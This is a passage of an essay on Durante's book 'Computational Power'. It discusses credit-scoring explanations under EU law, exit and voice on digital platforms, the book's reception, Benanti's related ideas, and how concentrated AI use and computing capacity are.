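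Suppose Anna has now made 30 monthly payments on time and missed one five months ago, when she was in hospital. She starts with 500 points, gains 60 for the payments and 30 for low use of credit, and loses 40 for the missed payment. Her total is 550, so the bank refuses her.

| What is different | Score | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 550 | 580 | Refused |
| She missed no payment | 590 | 580 | Approved |
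| She has 15 more months of payments on time | 580 | 580 | Approved |
| The bank requires 550 | 550 | 550 | Approved |

The bank could truthfully give her either the second row or the third as the explanation. She can act only on the third, since the missed payment in the second is in the past. Which row is "nearest" depends on how many months of payments count as equal to one missed payment, and the bank chooses that number.

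In February 2025 the EU court came close to endorsing this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

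The bank is unlikely to offer Anna the last row of the table. If it raised the requirement from 550 to 580 last month to lend less, it refused her for a reason that has nothing to do with her. It can still truthfully tell her that she would have had the loan if she had not missed a payment, and she will probably conclude that the refusal was her own fault. She will not learn why a missed payment lowers a score by 40 points whatever the cause, or whether the formula will be the same in 15 months. The explanation does show her how to adapt to the formula, so this kind of legal remedy can reinforce the adaptation that Durante describes.

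Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactuals and transparency both make people dependent, although they promise to empower them. Her subject is government, but the point applies to Anna, who depends on the bank to choose the comparison. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people's reasons for wanting an explanation call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. That claim seems too strong for a formula that fits on an index card, but more plausible for a model with billions of parameters. Even a limited explanation would help Anna if she had never missed a payment, because she would spot the bank's mistake.

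Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers credit scoring and applies even if the decision is not fully automated. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether a borrower could rely on it before the end of 2027. Anna may never be able to rely on it, because if the bank's staff wrote the points formula by hand, it probably isn't an AI system under the Act, which excludes programs that merely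 carry out rules people have written.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The book's ninth chapter takes its title from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, who later summarised his scheme in *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008). People in an unsatisfactory relationship can withdraw from it (exit) or try to improve it through communication (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. He concluded that the customers who would have complained most had already left. Exit can therefore weaken voice, but people who cannot leave are also easy to ignore.

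A wedding photographer who finds most of her clients on a photo-sharing platform is in that second position. When the company changes how it ranks posts, most of her 8,000 followers stop seeing hers. The GDPR lets her take a copy of the data she provided, but she would keep her followers only if they moved with her. Steinsson argues in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* that users of large platforms lose their voice because, like her, they can't credibly threaten to leave, whereas businesses and states keep more influence.

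The photographer can complain, but if she does so on the platform, the new ranking also determines how many people read her complaint. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, observe that online communities give people plenty of room to express themselves but usually no direct control over policy. Her decision to stay is little evidence of her loyalty, though the company's managers could easily mistake it for satisfaction.

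The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 strengthens voice somewhat. A platform that demotes someone's post for breaking its rules has to give reasons and handle a complaint, and the user can take the dispute to an outside body. These rights don't help the photographer, because the company changed the ranking for everyone and didn't accuse her of breaking a rule.

### Enemies and opponents

Durante hopes to turn enemies into opponents. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe draws a similar contrast between an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, and an adversary, whose right to take part one accepts. Opponents in this sense need rules that the stronger side can't change while they compete, and a neutral party to enforce them. But a large platform company often writes and enforces the rules of its marketplace while also selling its own goods there.

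It is much less clear who should be the referee. The publisher's description of *Computational Power* mentions no court, parliament or regulator. In 2016, Pagallo and Durante called for "an institutional forum" where the public could deliberate about law and technology, but they did not say who would sit in it or whom its decisions would bind. The data protection authorities and courts in Durante's slides have real powers, but as the slides describe them, they deal with requests from one person at a time, while the bank's advantage comes from having everyone's records.

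The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, adopted a year after the English edition, is the closest thing to Durante's referee. It aims at "contestable and fair markets". It forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, requires the biggest messaging services to connect with smaller ones on request, and lets the European Commission fine offenders up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover. The Act mostly deals with competition between companies. Anna isn't competing with her bank, and a rival bank would help her only if it scored applicants differently.

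## Reception and later development, 2020 to 2026

The Digital Markets Act addresses a problem that Durante's book also raised, but the book has drawn little public discussion. Searches in Italian and English found no full review of either edition, though a subscription-only journal may have published one. The evidence of the book's reception is mainly seminars, one endorsement and a modest number of citations.

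### Seminars and an endorsement

On 10 June 2020 Durante and Floridi spoke about the Italian edition at a two-hour online seminar in Turin. The invitation, Nexa Center for Internet and Society's *130° Mercoledì di Nexa* (2020), recommends the book and mentions that an English translation is under way, but it does not record what Floridi thought of the argument. Floridi was not a detached reader, since Durante had translated three of his books and written a guide to his philosophy. According to Durante's *Curriculum Vitae*, Google's EU public policy department funded his fellowship under Floridi and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo from September 2020 to January 2021.

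Exactly a year after the Turin seminar, CAS SEE, a centre for advanced studies at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, hosted Durante for a seminar on the English edition. Its announcement follows the publisher's description almost word for word and contains no independent assessment of the book. A talk Durante gave in November 2020, at a workshop on automated transport at the University of South Australia, is better evidence of where he thought the idea could be applied. He spoke there on computational power, epistemology and "new mobility planning".

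Anthony Elliott, a sociologist at the same university, wrote the endorsement on the publisher's page for *Computational Power*. He calls the book a "remarkable confrontation" with the digital revolution but does not discuss any of its arguments. Elliott co-edits *Antinomies*, the series in which the book appeared, with Jennifer Rutherford, and he edited the 2021 handbook that contains Durante's chapter on AI and worldviews. His praise explains why the series took the book, but it is not an independent review.

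### Eighteen citations and a footnote

In May 2026 the University of Turin's repository listed 18 citations of *Computational Power* in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, or between three and four a year. Scopus covers English-language journals better than Italian books, so the count probably misses some citations in Italy, where the argument first appeared. It also counts a chapter of criticism the same as a footnote.

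De Stefano's article *La razionalità algoritmica* (2024), which traces algorithmic thinking from ancient rituals to AI, cites the Italian edition in a footnote. He recommends Durante's book, together with Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, to readers who want a survey of the most harmful uses of algorithms in decisions. He uses the book here as a source of examples and leaves aside its thesis about adaptation. The other works that cite the book may discuss that thesis more fully.

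Part of De Stefano's argument is close to the thesis, so he could have used it. Following the philosopher Nicola Russo, he holds that a machine often comes before the science that explains it, and that scientists then use the machine to understand nature. The steam engine is one of his examples. Engineers wanted more work out of it, and this practical problem led the French physicist Sadi Carnot to the principles of thermodynamics. De Stefano also warns that although machines work by the laws of nature, it is a fallacy to conclude that nature works like a machine.

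Durante describes a similar shift, from using a machine to picturing the world in its terms. If De Stefano and Russo are right, scientists made this shift long before anyone built a computer. Thermodynamics, which came from such a shift, is also excellent physics, so a machine can give people a better picture of the world than they had before. Durante's thesis allows for this, but readers would not expect it from his language of subverted orders and struggles between enemies.

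### Durante's work since the book

The 2025 chapter "Computational Power in the Digital World" probably began as a 2019 talk, so it is less of an update than its date suggests. Durante gave a talk with the same title in Bangkok in October 2019, at a conference called "Governing the Future: Digitalization, Artificial Intelligence, Dataism", which is also the title of the 2025 volume. He may have revised the text since, but the chapter's abstract doesn't mention language models.

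The abstract's emphasis also fits 2019. In it, Durante links power in the digital world to big technology companies and their stores of data, but "primarily" to the spread of new forms of knowledge. The publishers' descriptions had the same emphasis in 2019 but focused on concentration in 2021. The chapter more likely preserves his earlier emphasis than shows that he was less worried about concentration again by 2025, as the order of publication could suggest.

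In the abstract, Durante defines computational power as the power to turn inputs into outputs and says that contemporary power is "mostly" of this kind. The definition is too broad on its own, because it also covers a thermostat, and nobody has to adapt their picture of the world to a thermostat. It has to be read with the rest of the abstract, where he asks who will adapt to whose representation. The word "mostly" also seems to conflict with his earlier statement that computational power equips economic, legal and political power without replacing them (Durante, 2021). The two statements are compatible if he means that older powers now operate mostly through computation.

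Durante's main editorial project since the book is *The De Gruyter Handbook on Law and Digital Technologies*, edited with his Turin colleague Ugo Pagallo. Its 24 chapters cover subjects from blockchain to space debris. Durante and Pagallo aim, among other things, to rethink basic legal notions such as person, autonomy, sovereignty and the rule of law. They treat law as one of several competing forms of regulation, alongside the economy, social norms and design. This continues their interest in techno-regulation from a joint 2016 paper, and the handbook has chapters on regulation by design and the right to a human judge. The phrase "computational power" appears neither in the publisher's description nor in any chapter title, so the handbook extends Durante's legal interests more clearly than it extends the book's thesis.

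He has also worked on who should pay when a delegated task goes wrong. In May 2019 he co-organised a workshop at Tilburg on AI, robotics and legal responsibility, and in 2022 he and Floridi published *A Legal Principles-Based Framework for AI Liability Regulation*. Liability is the most practical form of the "delegation problem", because an injured person needs to know whom to sue. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a borrower like Anna, whose only loss is a loan she did not get, would receive nothing.

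Durante's CV lists him as a member of "Investigating Conversational AI: Development, Usage and Governance", a project that the University of South Australia ran with Australian government funding from 2022 to 2025, the years when ChatGPT made conversational systems popular. His membership does not show what he concluded about these systems, and it would be a mistake to read the 2019 thesis as his considered view of language models.

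### Benanti's "potere computazionale"

In Italian newspapers today, the phrase *potere computazionale* is more likely to appear in an article about Paolo Benanti than in one about Durante. Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethicist of technology, advised Pope Francis on AI. His book *La nuova logica del dominio* has the phrase in its subtitle, and national newspapers reviewed it in April and June 2026.

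In *The Time is Out of Joint*, a lecture at the university in Reggio Calabria, Benanti (2025) starts from objects whose software determines what they can do. His main example is from July 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles and refunded 99 cents for each. The company that had uploaded the books did not hold the rights to them, but a bookshop that had sold pirated paperbacks could not have taken them back off people's shelves.

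Benanti analyses the change using three powers that Roman lawyers gave to an owner: to use a thing, take its fruits and dispose of it. A Kindle's owner owns the device but only licenses the software and the books. The licence limits how she may use a book and forbids her to resell it, and Amazon keeps the power to dispose of it. Benanti calls this a halved form of ownership.

This is a different idea from Durante's. Amazon could delete the books because it controlled the software, and the deletion did not depend on changing its customers' habits or beliefs. Durante's account would apply to an earlier step, when readers moved their libraries to a device that somebody else could alter. His account is better at explaining power that works without an order, as in Anna's case.

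Benanti and Durante also differ about what happens to older forms of power. Benanti describes a passage from disciplinary power, which the French philosopher Michel Foucault found in prisons and factories, to computational power as the dominant form of social control. Durante argued in 2021 that the older forms survive with new tools. His account fits the examples in both their works better. Even Amazon deleted Orwell's novels because a rights holder had complained under copyright, a very traditional legal power.

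Benanti does not mention Durante in the lecture or its notes, where he relies mainly on the American writers Adam Greenfield and David Weinberger. Maffettone's *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere* names the thinkers behind the book, including Gilles Deleuze, Foucault and Byung-Chul Han, but not Durante. The book's fifty pages of notes, which Gaggi (2026) mentions in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, could still cite him. The shared phrase is not evidence of borrowing, because it is the ordinary Italian term for processing capacity and Benanti also uses it in that sense.

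He does apply it to language models, which Durante's book was too early to cover. In the lecture he argues that a few companies could come to determine what people can know and how they think and express it. This would be the strongest form of the adaptation of people's picture of the world, but he offers no measurements, so it is still a conjecture.

### Is the revolution an everyday one?

According to the CAS SEE announcement, Durante claims that the digital revolution is "profound, unnoticed and widespread". "Widespread" is the easiest of these to check. Benanti reports that the internet reached its first billion users in 2005 and 4.5 billion, nearly 60% of humanity, in 2020, so being online was already ordinary by the time the Italian edition appeared.

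AI has spread faster. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), about one person in seven if each user is a different person. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025), but the 2026 figure covers all of OpenAI's products. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). The OpenAI and Gemini totals can't be added because many people use both and one count is weekly while the other is monthly.

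These figures are good evidence that the technology is widely used, but not that its effects are profound. Someone who asks for a single recipe counts as a weekly user, just like someone who hands over most of her work. The figures also leave out many of the people Durante had in mind, people like Anna, who does not use her bank's formula but whose loan depends on it. A count of automated decisions would come closer to measuring what he claims. Benanti says that by the end of the 2010s AI was handling billions of them a day, from credit approvals to social media feeds, but he gives no source, and the figure would count choosing a video the same as refusing a mortgage.

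Durante's description "unnoticed" no longer fits AI well. Gaggi reports that Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, told journalism students that AI was taking on an ever wider, even dominant, role in people's lives, and that he called for rules. The description still suits scoring formulas and ranking systems, which remain much less visible than chatbots.

His contrast between everyday habits and grand ambitions such as colonising the Moon also needs qualifying, because people may take up a technology to save ten minutes on an email while those who finance it have much larger plans. Benanti lists permanent Moon bases and the beliefs of Silicon Valley investors among the characteristics of the present age.

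### Does the power concentrate?

Durante hedges this claim with "often" and "likely". Gaggi, summarising Benanti, writes that four or five companies dominate AI. He finds their position stronger than IBM's in the mainframe era, because IBM's computers ran only the operations of businesses and governments.

Computing capacity is very uneven. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. However, the estimate compares only two sites. Measuring how concentrated capacity is would require adding up each company's sites and dividing by the world total.

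Durante's thesis does not rest on capacity. SpaceX owns the largest site, while OpenAI and Google own the services with a billion users. If power depends on how many people arrange their lives around a system, user figures are a better guide to it than capacity. They show that both companies have enormous reach, but also that they compete, since Gemini gained 350 million users in a year while OpenAI was far ahead. Google could offer the app to people who already used its search engine and phones. That may be the sort of advantage Durante calls unjust, though user counts can't establish whether it is.

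Some developers also let others run their models. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by early December it led open-weight models on one independent index. A bank with enough hardware can run it without asking Moonshot for permission. This makes the bank less dependent on a developer but does not help Anna, who still has to satisfy whatever system the bank chooses. For her, the relevant market share would be the proportion of lenders that use the same score.
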